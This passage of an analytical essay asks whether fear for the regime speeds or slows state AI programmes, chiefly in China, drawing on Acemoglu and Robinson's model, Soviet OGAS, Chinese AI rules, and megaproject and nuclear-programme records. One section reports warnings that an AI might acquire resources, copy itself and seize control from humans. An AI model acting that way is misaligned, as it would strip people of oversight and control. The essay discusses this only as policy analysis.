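That month China's leader, Xi Jinping, complained at a meeting on urban development that new projects were always in the same few fields, including AI and computing power. *People's Daily*, which had once celebrated the satellites, quoted him on its front page: "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" (quoted in Free Malaysia Today, *Xi questions local officials on EV, AI plans in rare rebuke*, 2025).

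This is evidence against the simple version of the claim that insecure rulers push AI for political benefit regardless of its returns. If Beijing had wanted the centres mainly as a display, or as income for local allies, it would have had no reason to embarrass the people who built them, and even less reason to demand paying customers. The central government also did not simply persist despite the poor returns.

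A defender of the claim could reply that Xi protected himself by blaming the provinces for a boom that Beijing had started, and that a ruler who bases his legitimacy on prosperity has a political interest in stopping waste, especially when prices are falling, as they were in China. Both replies are plausible, but the second makes the theory harder to test. If regime security predicts both waste and its correction, neither outcome is evidence for it. A test would require specifying in advance which projects a ruler will let fail. The patronage model does this by predicting that projects will survive an audit if they benefit people the ruler needs. Nobody has yet compared the cancelled Chinese centres with the surviving ones to see whether politically useful owners fared better.

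At a meeting of the party's top leaders in 2025, Xi called for overall plans to build more computing infrastructure, according to a speech translated by CSET (2025). The industry ministry's think tank wants to connect public computing centres across the country by 2028 and sell their spare capacity through one state-run cloud service. This is difficult because the centres use incompatible chips and many of the western ones respond too slowly for real-time work. In June 2026 the government was drafting a much larger five-year plan for a national network of AI data centres, which would cost roughly $295 billion and use 80% domestic technology, according to Constantin's *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (2026). The next month, the planners required new data centres to be designed together with renewable power projects, according to DIGITIMES's *China folds data centers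 into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (2026).

*Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) found that towns and counties were still competing for data centres a year after Xi's question. Officials in the southern city of Dongguan announced a 100-billion-yuan computing park on a barren island off the small town of Shatian. That is about four times the state investment Reuters found for the entire country in 2024, although the Dongguan figure is for a 2030 plan rather than signed contracts. Jiashan, a little-known county next to Shanghai, opened the first half of a 5-billion-yuan centre, which is at least close to customers. The 2025 ban on small projects may have encouraged ambitious officials to propose big ones.

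The 80% target could also cause the next distortion. According to the Huxiu analysis, most Chinese-made chips can run AI models but lack the mature software that makes Nvidia's chips convenient, so few companies adopt them on a large scale even though centres install them. A province could therefore reach 80% with machines that stay idle. Beijing could guard against this by counting only computing that customers pay for and checking that the customers aren't other branches of the state.

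### A surplus and a shortage at once

The idle centres give a misleading picture of Chinese AI as a whole. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracked more than 1,000 data-centre facilities and put China's capacity at over 24 gigawatts, second only to that of the United States. It describes the belief that China's data centres are empty as a lazy assumption. Vacancy rates are high, but AI companies are short of capacity, partly because American export restrictions limit the supply of chips. An executive at a Shanghai network company told Yicai Global in November 2026 that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time" (*China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*).

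Much of the demand for data centres comes from private companies. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, occupies about a fifth of China's delivered capacity and rents nearly all of it. Its rivals Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu made $20 billion in capital investments in the second quarter of 2026, while the state investment that Reuters found for all of 2024 comes to less than $4 billion. These figures cover different years and different kinds of spending, and the state also builds through its telecoms companies, which own a third of national capacity. Even so, the projects that local officials built to please Beijing look like a modest part of the whole, and targets from above explain the empty data halls in western China much better than they explain the country's best models.

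### Markets simplify too

Scott's critics point out that private firms behave in similar ways. Farrell and Fourcade show that markets also depend on crude categories. Merchants could not trade grain over long distances until it was sorted into standard grades, and buyers drew up grades that favoured themselves over farmers. Large companies also built bureaucracies. Farrell and Fourcade call the latest version "high-tech modernism", in which machine-learning systems sort people and things, as clerks with filing cabinets once did.

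The main difference they see is in how errors reach the people in charge. Under the older high modernism, people usually knew which category officials had put them in and could complain, though an authoritarian government might ignore or punish them. A machine-learning system adjusts its categories automatically according to how people react, often without their knowing the categories exist. It therefore corrects itself quickly, but only towards the goal its owner has set, such as keeping people on a website.

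A planner could use such systems to avoid relying on officials who lie. A ministry that reads a data centre's electricity meter does not have to rely on the provincial governor's figures. But somebody still has to choose what to measure, and a centre can use electricity on useless work. Farrell thinks it an open question whether language models, which absorb much informal knowledge from text, will ease or worsen the problems Scott described. The prospects are poorer for a government that punishes frank speech, because language models, like its censorship software, learn badly from frightened people.

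Companies overbuild too. In the late 1990s American firms laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed, and the dot-com crash ruined their plans. The unused cable later carried much of the internet's growth, and Sixth Tone suggests that China's dormant centres might also become useful later. The comparison fits the buildings and power lines better than the chips, which go out of date within a few years, whereas cable lasts for decades. A government can also keep overbuilding for longer than private investors can, though the hundred or so cancellations show that Chinese local governments have limits too.

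Some plans made at the top have worked. The American government set the goal of a Moon landing and reached it. China's state grid companies spent 24% more than planned in the five years to 2025 and intend to spend another 40% on top of that by 2030. According to Everlyn and colleagues, China is largely free of the power shortages that delay data centres elsewhere, and builders there routinely finish a 100-megawatt site in under a year. ByteDance can rent so much capacity partly because planners built the power supply. Scott himself conceded that modern life depends on large systems of this kind.

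Officials would have struggled to fake either result, because millions of people notice when a rocket fails or the lights go out. Only a few people know how much grain a remote county harvested or how busy its computers are, so those figures are easier to fake. If a government sets its AI targets in gigawatts and petaflops, officials can meet them without producing anything useful. A released model is harder to misrepresent because foreigners can test it the day it comes out.

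## When fear for the regime slows AI down

An insecure government has reason to spend more on AI to buy cameras, pay supporters and impress visitors. But a new technology can also make rulers easier to remove, which gives them a reason to slow it down. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) asked why some nineteenth-century emperors rejected railways and factories that would have made them richer.

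A ruler may refuse a change that would benefit everyone else if it threatens his power, because nobody can credibly promise to compensate him after he has lost it. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the "political replacement effect". An older explanation is that people who profit from old methods block new ones to protect their income. Acemoglu and Robinson find this incomplete, because a group strong enough to forbid factories could instead allow them and tax the owners. Britain's landowning aristocracy accepted industry even though it hurt land values, because the aristocracy kept its political power.

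They suggest several reasons why new technology could weaken a ruler. It may enrich his rivals, as industry enriched the middle class. It may also change where the threats to him are. A ruler who knows which regions are rebellious can concentrate his troops there, but after an upheaval he no longer knows and has to spread them thinly. And a ruler who has survived this long is probably good at handling the country as it is, but that is little evidence that he could handle a different one.

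### Why rulers in the middle block most

In the model, a ruler decides whether to adopt a technology that multiplies output by α. Citizens then decide whether to replace him, at a cost that varies by chance. Let μ stand for his advantage over rivals, and let γ be the number of times larger that advantage is if nothing changes. His chance of staying in power is

0.5 + μ if he adopts the technology

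0.5 + γμ − (α − 1) if he blocks it

and neither chance can fall below 0 or rise above 1. The last term is the income that citizens miss when he blocks, which makes them readier to remove him. Because his tax revenue grows with output, he adopts if α times the first chance is at least as large as the second.

Suppose that the technology raises output by 10%, so that α is 1.1, and that γ is 2:

| Advantage over rivals (μ) | Survival chance if he adopts | Worth of adopting | Survival chance, and worth, if he blocks | Choice |
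|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.40 | Adopts |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.60 | Adopts |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.825 | 0.90 | Blocks |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 | Adopts |

The ruler in the first row has rivals as good as he is, and citizens would punish him for holding them back. The ruler in the last row can't lose power whatever he does, so he takes the extra revenue. Only the ruler with a moderate advantage over his rivals has reason to fear losing it.

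The ruler would stop blocking the technology if it raised output by more than about 14%, and many people expect AI to raise output by far more than that. He is more willing to block it when holding office brings him income that doesn't depend on the technology, such as rent from land.

A foreign threat has the opposite effect. Suppose a stronger neighbour would conquer the country 50% of the time if the ruler in the third row blocks, and 45% of the time if he adopts. Adopting is then worth 0.825 × 0.55 = 0.454 to him and blocking is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so he narrowly prefers to adopt.

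The model therefore doesn't predict that the most frightened governments resist technology most. Nobody can directly measure a ruler's advantage over his rivals, so it is also easy to fit the explanation to the outcome. Acemoglu and Robinson call for better measures of political competition and describe their reading of history as "necessarily speculative".

### Railways in Austria and Russia

Austria is their clearest case. Emperor Francis I and his officials feared that factories would create a working class receptive to the ideas of the French Revolution. He rejected a proposal for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", and Austria did not get its first steam railway until after his death in 1835. The government began to promote industry vigorously only after the revolution of 1848, which Francis's policy had failed to prevent.

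The Russian case is weaker. Acemoglu and Robinson write that Russia built only one railway line under Nicholas I, who ruled from 1825 to 1855, because the state feared that trains would let rebellious workers move around. Russia built at least two, a short line to Tsarskoe Selo that opened in 1837 and the 400-mile line between St Petersburg and Moscow that opened in 1851. The historian Richard Mowbray Haywood studied both lines in the archives. He concluded that the tsar and his bureaucracy, rather than the rest of society, led Russia's modernisation, according to a review by his son, The Worthy House's *Russia Enters the Railway Age, 1842–1855* (2025).

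Many of Tsar Nicholas's advisers opposed railways, and he overruled them, but their reasons were often practical. J. N. Westwood, reviewing Haywood's first book, *The Beginnings of Railway Development in Russia* (1969), lists the harsh climate, a canal system that other nations envied and a shortage of private capital. *The Beginnings of Railways in Russia* recounts that the finance minister, Count Kankrin, thought the money would do more good in agriculture.

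Two railways in thirty years is still very few for an empire of that size, and Russia built many more after losing the Crimean War in 1856. This fits the prediction about foreign threats, but it also fits a government that was short of money and then learned from the war how badly it needed railways to move its army. The regime's fear was reasonable, since industry did bring unrest to Russian cities and contributed to the revolution of 1905.

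After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's rulers industrialised quickly while limiting the threat to their own power. They left much of the new industry to a few wealthy families close to the government and copied a Prussian constitution that kept power with the elite. A government that can decide who will own a technology can reduce the political risk of adopting it instead of blocking it.

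### The Soviet computer network

The Soviet Union faced a similar choice over computers. On October 1, 1970, the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov went to the Kremlin to ask the Politburo, the party's top leadership, for money to build the All-State Automated System, known by its Russian initials as OGAS. According to CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*, the network would have kept central planning but sped it up with computer models and perhaps electronic money. The Politburo did not provide the funds he needed.

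The Soviet government had been suspicious of such ideas before. In the early 1950s the Soviet press attacked cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, as a "modish pseudo-theory", and libraries withdrew the book that founded it. Meanwhile, the state was secretly building computers to help design the hydrogen bomb. The historian Slava Gerovitch recounts this in the Nautilus article *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015). By 1961, after Stalin's death, the party was promising in its programme that computers would help build communism.

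By then the resistance came from the bureaucracy. According to Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009), computerised decision-making threatened the established hierarchy, and officials at every level stalled it with endless reviews and reorganisations. According to a declassified CIA report on Soviet factory computing, senior managers could fear that shared computing would weaken their control, while their subordinates could fear closer supervision, because tightly connected systems leave "little room for error or obfuscation".

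A shortage of computers was also a problem. The Moscow institute responsible for designing the economic network got its first machine in 1967 and had to install it in a local high school. But Peters (2016), in *The Soviet Internet*, blames infighting among institutions for the network's failure. He rejects technological backwardness as the explanation because the Soviet military had working networks.

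The ministries bought computers in the 1970s, but each built a system incompatible with the others and used it to protect its power. The number of documents circulating in the economy rose from roughly 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s. A factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to produce an ordinary flat iron.

OGAS shows that fear of losing power can stop a computing project, but officials worried about their own ministries were the most afraid. The party leadership might have gained from a network that showed it what its factories were really doing. Acemoglu and Robinson's model has a single ruler, so it leaves out this kind of blocking by officials. Such blocking could also affect AI, because a ruler who orders a system to monitor the bureaucracy has to rely on the bureaucracy to install it.

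CIA analysts mistook the enthusiasm of Soviet scientists for government policy, and in October 1962 an adviser to President Kennedy warned that the Soviet Union might have "a radically new production technology" by 1970.

### What China registers and reviews

Chinese regulators pay special attention to technology that can bring people together. Since March 1, 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can shape public opinion or mobilise society have had to register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. The same rules also serve ordinary purposes, such as letting users switch off personalised recommendations and requiring delivery platforms to protect drivers' working conditions.

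China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 15, 2023, apply to systems that produce text, images or other content for the Chinese public. They require output to reflect "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to subvert the state. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before launch and register their algorithms.

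A technical standard from February 2024 turned these principles into a test. A developer draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank it has prepared, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list. It may refuse no more than 5% of the questions on another list, which includes some about China's history and political system, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse all political questions.

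Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, and the same article calls for closer supervision of AI's risks.

The clearest sign that the review slows developers is the delayed release of Ernie Bot, the chatbot of the search company Baidu. Baidu presented it on March 16, 2023, but opened it to the public only on August 31, two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. Five and a half months is a long time in this industry, though Baidu may have needed some of it to improve the product. Developers also have to pay for testing, filters and staff who keep up with forbidden topics, which is probably harder for a small company than for Baidu. Still, regulators had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024,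 so the review had not kept the market closed.

The Interim Measures exempt research and any system not offered to the Chinese public. Regulators also softened them before they took effect. The draft of April 2023 would have required AI output to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee, while the final text calls for effective steps to improve accuracy. The rules therefore mostly delay the release of chatbots and restrict their answers. They didn't stop the Chinese company DeepSeek from publishing a reasoning model in January 2025 that came close to the best American ones.

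### The technology crackdown

The campaign against China's technology companies between 2020 and 2022 fits the replacement effect more closely, because its targets had become rich and influential outside the party. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Days later, they halted what would have been the largest share sale in history, by Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power. The ride-hailing company Didi, which had listed in New York despite regulators' concerns about its data, was fined 8 billion yuan in 2022.

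Each of these actions also had an ordinary justification. Ant arranged enormous amounts of consumer lending but kept little of the risk, and Alibaba pressured merchants not to sell on rival sites. American and European regulators were pursuing their own large technology companies over similar conduct. The speed and timing of the action against Ant suggest that Ma's speech mattered, but regulators had reason to worry about the company before he gave it.

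Chinese technology companies lost more than a trillion dollars in market value in this period. Rising interest rates and pandemic lockdowns caused part of the loss, and share prices don't measure how much AI research a company gave up. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, no Chinese company had a comparable product ready for the public, but neither did Google.

Beijing then changed course. In February 2025 Xi Jinping held a televised meeting with private entrepreneurs, including Ma. By then growth had slowed and the United States had restricted the sale of advanced chips to China. Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts less blocking under such foreign pressure. An equally good explanation is that the campaign had achieved its purpose, since the entrepreneurs now knew who was in charge. In that case the government, like Japan's rulers, had secured the owners' obedience before encouraging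 the industry.

### Would a machine replace the party?

Some people think a ruling party should fear superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) more than any other technology. A party that builds such a system may be unable to control it, and would then lose power to it. The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for limits on advanced AI, concludes that China's government has reason not to build even artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual tasks. He told CNBC's *China's AI balancing act* (2024) that this would be true even if the United States didn't exist, "because they want to be in control".

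Tegmark supported this with a story he heard from Elon Musk. At a high-level meeting in early 2023, Musk reportedly told Chinese officials that a superintelligence, rather than the Communist Party, would end up controlling China. The officials reacted strongly, and less than a month later, Tegmark said, China issued its first AI regulations.

Musk has told the story himself, so Tegmark's memory is not the only source for it. In July 2023, he said on a public call that he had given senior leaders this warning and thought it had "resonated", according to the South China Morning Post. In September, he told US senators that he had raised the subject in China, Fortune (2023) reports. But all these accounts come from Musk, whose company Tesla has a factory in Shanghai. Edgerton reports that he admitted to having "some vested interests in China". Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman on the same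 call, doubted that Beijing would be a constructive partner. CNBC could not immediately reach China's foreign ministry for comment.

The dates don't support the idea that Musk's warning produced the rules. When he visited at the end of May 2023, the algorithm registry was more than a year old, and regulators had already published the draft rules for generative AI on April 11. The final version, published on July 13, was looser than the draft. An earlier, unreported meeting would fit Tegmark's account better, but the rules are about what chatbots tell the public and contain nothing about a machine taking power.

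Official statements also suggest that China's government did not see AGI as a threat to its existence. On April 28, 2023, a month before Musk arrived, the Politburo called for attention to developing AGI and preventing its risks, and it put development first.

Chinese officials and scientists take loss of control seriously. In September 2024, a national standards committee warned in a governance framework that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. Pekingnology reports that in 2026 the policy scholar Xue Lan and the AI researcher Zeng Yi joined a discussion at the US Capitol about dangers that no country can manage alone. But the committee and the two scholars described a danger to humanity, which would give any government a reason for caution. Their statements don't show that the party fears for its own rule, though it might not say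 so openly if it did.

The argument also holds only if the party believes it could not control a superintelligence. Leaders who expected it to obey them would see it as the most powerful tool for ruling that anyone has ever had. Giving it up would protect them only if foreign rivals also gave it up, because a rival's superintelligence could threaten the party. Tegmark's point about a world without the United States leaves out this pressure from rivals, which in Acemoglu and Robinson's model makes rulers adopt technology they would prefer to block.

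### Jobs and the promise of prosperity

Even a government that doesn't believe in superintelligence can worry about unemployment. If it bases its right to rule on rising incomes, AI that replaces office workers could undermine that claim. In the blocking model, citizens are less likely to remove a ruler who makes them richer. But if wages fall while most of the gains go to the owners of AI systems, the ruler faces upheaval without gaining public support, and blocking AI becomes more attractive.

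China's government is sensitive about jobs. Official urban unemployment among people aged 16 to 24 reached 21.3% in June 2023, and in August the statistics bureau stopped publishing the figure for several months. It said it needed to improve its method. The new series excludes students and began at a lower level. A sudden fall in AI investment could also hurt the government, which would find it hard to avoid blame for the crash if it had taken credit for the boom.

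So far, these worries have not led Beijing to hold AI back. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and devices in important areas by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The government may expect new industries to replace the lost jobs, or a shrinking workforce to make the losses bearable. If workers in one occupation protest, it can also slow AI there without slowing research. Job losses are therefore a reason to expect local delays more than a national halt. They give elected governments the same reason to delay AI, since unemployed people vote.

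### Watching people and letting them organise

If regime security shapes AI policy, insecure governments should speed up AI used to watch people and slow down AI that lets people organise or act independently. China's police purchases fit the first prediction. Its algorithm registry fits the second unusually well, because whether a system must be registered depends on its power to mobilise society. Francis I's refusal to allow the railway also fits the second, since a railway would have carried agitators as easily as soldiers.

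OGAS does not fit the prediction, because it would have helped the leadership watch the economy but was never built. The prediction assumes that a government has a single set of fears, and it fails where the officials who have to build a system are also the people it would expose. Nicholas I's railways are also hard to reconcile with the prediction, because they let people travel and the tsar still wanted more of them. He may have trusted a state railway more than a private one, but his advisers' objections were mostly about money and climate.

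The hardest fact for the prediction to explain is that Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download. Users can run these models on their own computers, where no censor reads the conversation, and retrain them to discuss forbidden subjects. A government that put control first should have stopped this. Beijing has tolerated and often praised it, perhaps because free models win foreign users and few Chinese citizens have the equipment to run the largest ones. The target for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, is also hard to reconcile with a general fear of independent action.

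The prediction holds better if it covers only tools that help many people act together without going through a company the government can punish. It would then apply to an agent that arranges for 10,000 strangers to meet in a square, but not to one that books one person's train ticket. As downloadable models become small enough to run on an ordinary phone, Chinese regulators' response could reveal their priorities. If they leave those models alone even when people use them to organise, regime security explains less of China's AI policy than the registry suggests.

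## How earlier state megaprojects turned out

Large AI programmes are too recent to have much of a record, but governments have built railways, dams, reactors and bombs for generations. Many of those projects went badly for reasons unrelated to keeping a ruler in power. If an AI programme runs late or over budget, that does not necessarily mean it was meant to protect the regime.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of project planning, has spent decades collecting the results of large projects, and his database now covers more than 16,000. His co-author Dan Gardner gives the overall figures in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023). A little under half of the projects came in on budget, about 8.5% were on budget and on time, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. This test is strict because it counts small misses as failures, so a railway that opens a week late fails.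 Very large projects do worse on cost. According to *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), nine out of ten exceed their budgets, private as well as public, and 70 years of data show no improvement.

### Solar farms and nuclear reactors

Some types of project go wrong far more often than others. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, compared the final cost of 11,011 projects in 126 countries with the estimate at the time of the final decision to invest, after removing inflation:

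| Project type | Number of projects | Average cost overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Information technology (IT) | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |

Fewer than a fifth of IT projects go more than 50% over budget, but the average cost overrun is high because a few cost many times their estimates. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) suggests that these extreme overruns happen because the parts of an IT system depend on each other, so a fault in one can force changes in many others.

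Flyvbjerg and colleagues explain the ranking by modularity. A solar farm repeats one factory-made part thousands of times, so its builders get a lot of practice, and a faulty panel doesn't stop the others from working. Most nuclear plants are one-off designs. The paper classes solar, wind, pipelines and electricity transmission as "modular natives". Their average overrun was 12%, against 54% for everything else, and they also had fewer disasters. In the curve that the paper fits to the worst overruns, the chance that a project's cost reaches twice some high level, once it has reached that level, is

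2^(−α)

where α is about 2.63 for modular natives and 0.97 for the rest. Of the modular projects that reach 1.5 times their estimate, about one in six therefore goes on to reach three times. Of the others, about half do.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the ranking. Nobody has a good measure of modularity, so Flyvbjerg and colleagues used their own judgement to class four project types as modular, and those four have the smallest overruns. A group chosen that way was bound to have small overruns. The ranking has some outside support. A separate American study of energy projects also found nuclear power the riskiest and solar the safest, according to pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025).

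The data are also open to criticism. They include only projects with good written records, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues think are better managed than most. But some of the data come from reports by auditors, who may take more interest in failures. The size of an overrun also depends on the starting point chosen. If a government adds two stations to a railway after deciding to build it, the extra cost counts as an overrun, even though nobody misjudged the cost of the original line.

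### Optimism, lies and cheap estimates

Flyvbjerg and his co-authors found in 2002 that the cost estimates for 258 transport projects were mostly too low. Honest technical errors should have made the estimates too high about as often as too low, so they concluded that the planners were lying. *Does Infrastructure Investment Lead to Economic Growth or Economic Fragility* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2016) describes a "Machiavellian formula" for getting a project approved, in which promoters understate the costs and environmental damage and overstate the revenue and wider economic benefits.

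The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo blamed the planning fallacy, the tendency to imagine one's own project going smoothly. That tendency would also make estimates too low, so it is impossible to tell from the lopsided errors whether planners fooled themselves or others. Flyvbjerg has since put more weight on bias. To explain why forecasts have not improved, he says in ENR's *Study: Cost-Benefit Analyses for Projects Are 'Worse than Worthless'*, "People had the same brains in 1927 as in 1960 and 2013."

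Overruns can also happen without bias or lies. Suppose three proposed railways would each cost 100, and honest engineers estimate 80, 100 and 120. The estimates are right on average, but a government that picks the proposal with the lowest estimate will go 25% over budget.

The economist Albert Hirschman was more hopeful about underestimated costs. He thought planners also underestimate benefits, so a project nobody would have started had they known its true cost may still turn out well. *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015) tested this and found that costs were on average 39% above the forecast, while benefits were 10% below it. ENR reports that unexpected benefits more than covered the overrun in about a fifth of cases, so Hirschman was right about a minority of projects.

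A ruler who wants a project for its political benefit has little reason to question a low cost estimate, and officials who know this have little incentive to provide a realistic one. But private companies and elected governments also go over budget.

### Fast roads with few cars

Some people in rich democracies envy authoritarian governments for their ability to build. Ansar and colleagues tested whether that envy is justified, using 95 Chinese projects (74 roads and 21 railways) built between 1984 and 2008. Their data came from World Bank and Asian Development Bank loan files, which recorded both forecasts and results.

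Three-quarters of the 95 Chinese projects went over budget, and the average overrun across all 95 was 30.6%. These cost overruns were statistically indistinguishable from those of 806 transport projects in rich democracies. China was much better at keeping to schedule. Its projects took 4.3 years on average and finished 5.9% late, while those in rich democracies took 6.9 years and finished 42.7% late. Ansar and colleagues suspect that Chinese officials and contractors were rewarded for speed even when safety, quality and the treatment of displaced residents suffered. More realistic planning seems a less likely explanation, because it should have improved the cost estimates too.

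Traffic was on average only 5% below forecast, because shortfalls on some routes offset excess traffic on others. About two-thirds of the routes had too little traffic, by an average of 41%, and the remaining third had 61% more than expected, which caused congestion. Ansar and colleagues could compare costs with benefits for 65 projects. Costs exceeded benefits in 55% of them, another 17% produced a smaller return than promised, and only 28% were clearly worth building.

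The Yuanjiang–Mohei expressway was one of the failures. Planners had expected its benefits, including wider gains to the economy, to be 1.5 times its cost. Construction cost 24% more than planned, traffic was 49% below the forecast and tolls were 53% below it. Revenue was therefore about a quarter of what the planners had expected (0.51 × 0.47). Ansar and colleagues estimated the benefits at 0.3 times the cost.

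Defenders of such spending argue that roads should be judged as a network, because a road that doesn't connect to others is nearly useless until somebody builds the next one. Studies similarly found that telephone networks raised growth mainly once almost everyone had a line. Ansar and colleagues reply that wider benefits, where they exist, usually add only 10 to 20% to the direct ones, and that promoters can exaggerate them more easily than traffic. An extra 20% would be enough for a project whose direct benefits covered at least 83% of its cost. The expressway's benefits were only 0.3 times its cost, even with a generous allowance for wider gains. A better defence is that roads last for decades and China kept growing. But after eight years, the expressway's traffic had still not reached the level forecast for its first year.

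The sample contains only projects with development-bank loans and no high-speed railways, and Ansar and colleagues could not adjust for the projects' size or age. They predicted that infrastructure would cause a financial crisis in China unless the country built less and chose its projects better. Property prices have collapsed in the ten years since, but that crisis has not happened. In 2026 two of the same researchers, Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier, ranked China's skill at mass-producing solar panels, batteries and electric cars among the greatest innovations in history. Both judgements could be right, because a country that excels at mass-producing standard products may still be only average at digging tunnels. But the praise is based mostly on China's industrial output, since only 141 of the 11,011 projects in the newer data are Chinese.

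The Olympics allow a rough comparison of regimes because every host builds similar things by a fixed date. *Do Projects Learn Across Space and Time* (2026) puts the cost overrun at 2% for Beijing in 2008 and 149% for Beijing in 2022, under the same ruling party. Russia's Winter Games at Sochi went 289% over budget. Among the democracies, Vancouver's overrun was 13% and Rio de Janeiro's 352%. These figures are weak evidence because there have been so few Games and outsiders often cannot check the official accounts, but they give no sign that dictators control costs better or worse than elected governments. China's roads are a better comparison for AI. A government that rewards speed can finish a data centre early and still lack customers for it, as happened in China's western provinces.

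### Who wants the bomb

Nuclear weapons are a closer precedent for advanced AI than roads are, because they are dangerous and developed in secret. At first, a country's type of government seemed to make no difference to whether it pursued them. Way and Weeks (2014) argued in *Making It Personal* that researchers had missed the difference by treating all dictatorships alike. They looked separately at personalist regimes, in which one leader controls appointments, the security forces and most decisions.

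Way and Weeks expected personalist rulers to want nuclear weapons for their own safety. These rulers are tempting targets for foreign intervention, but an army strong enough to resist an invasion is also strong enough to overthrow them. Nuclear weapons deter foreign intervention and depend on scientists, who are less likely than generals to stage a coup. Personalist rulers also have few colleagues who can object to the expense.

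Way and Weeks (2012), in an earlier draft with the same title, report that personalist regimes pursued the bomb in 5.4% of their years in power between 1946 and 2009, against 2.7% for all other regimes. With a different list of nuclear programmes, the figures were 7% and 2.1%. Because a slow programme adds years of pursuit without any new decision, they also analysed programme starts alone. In one version of this test, a personalist regime was about 2.5 times as likely as any other regime to begin a programme in a given year.

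Only 15 to 17 programmes began in the period, so classifying a few governments differently could change the result. Way and Weeks count Stalin and Mao as personalist rulers, while a standard list treats their governments as party regimes. The data also show which governments pursued the bomb but not why. Personalist rulers may want it no more than other leaders do but have nobody to stop them. This is still the best statistical evidence that rulers concerned with their own security take up a dangerous technology more often, but it concerns a weapon that protects them directly by deterring invasion, which a language model would not do.

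### Why some rulers fail to build it

States that wanted nuclear weapons could not always build them. Jacques Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) reports that weapons projects became slower even as the technology became older and better known. All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded, taking about 17 years on average. South Africa needed five years and North Korea 29, while Libya gave up after 33.

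Hymans blames bad management. He argues that scientists work well when they have enough money, control their own methods and feel that the project matters to their country. In states with strong rules and professional civil services, leaders find it hard to interfere. Where a ruler governs through favours and personal loyalty, he can dismiss experts, impose impossible deadlines or put a relative in charge. Hymans says political control of Iraq's nuclear programme became suffocating after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law took it over in 1987.

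Critics of the book doubted that interference explains so much. In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), the political scientist Gaurav Kampani pointed out that Saddam left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987 and they still achieved little. Iraq had few trained engineers and weak industry. China's scientists suffered more interference than Iraq's and succeeded anyway. Hymans replied that a skilled general, Nie Rongzhen, had protected them from Mao's politics, and that the programme did worse whenever Mao's faction was strongest. His reply is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any successful programme could have had a protector. Earlier bomb-builders also included most of the world's leading industrial countries, and the United States was fighting a world war when it began its programme.

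Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer interviewed Iraqi and Libyan scientists and officials for her book *Unclear Physics* (2016). Her summary in Good Authority, *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016), describes rulers who supervised their nuclear programmes too little. In Libya, some employees stayed away because of the commute or took second jobs because the pay was poor, so the laboratories stood empty while the programme was supposed to be growing. Iraqi scientists hid major failures from Saddam. He realised they were not telling him everything, but he had no institution that could check their work.

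Braut-Hegghammer traces the failures of the Iraqi and Libyan nuclear weapons programs to the way the rulers protected themselves. Saddam Hussein had split the Iraqi state into competing parts, and Muammar Gaddafi had dismantled much of the Libyan one. This kept rivals weak but left few competent people to run or inspect a complicated project. Iraq, which kept more of its state, came close to a breakthrough before the 1991 Gulf War, while Libya never came close.

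Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about what the ruler did wrong, but a ruler who has weakened his institutions may both neglect a nuclear programme and interfere with it. He cannot tell which scientists are competent, so he leaves them alone until he loses patience and then sends in someone he trusts. The concern for regime security that makes such a ruler want the bomb can also prevent him from getting it. However, neither Saddam nor Gaddafi treated the bomb as his main priority, and wars and trouble at home diverted money and attention from it.

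### Soviet bombs and rockets

The Soviet Union is the main exception. Stalin put the bomb project under Lavrentiy Beria, who had run the secret police, and used prisoners to build many of its sites. The first Soviet bomb exploded in August 1949, four years after the full project began, and only the United States had been faster. The engineer Sergei Korolev, whose rocket launched Sputnik in 1957 and carried Yuri Gagarin into orbit in 1961, had been a prisoner in a labour camp and then in a prison design bureau.

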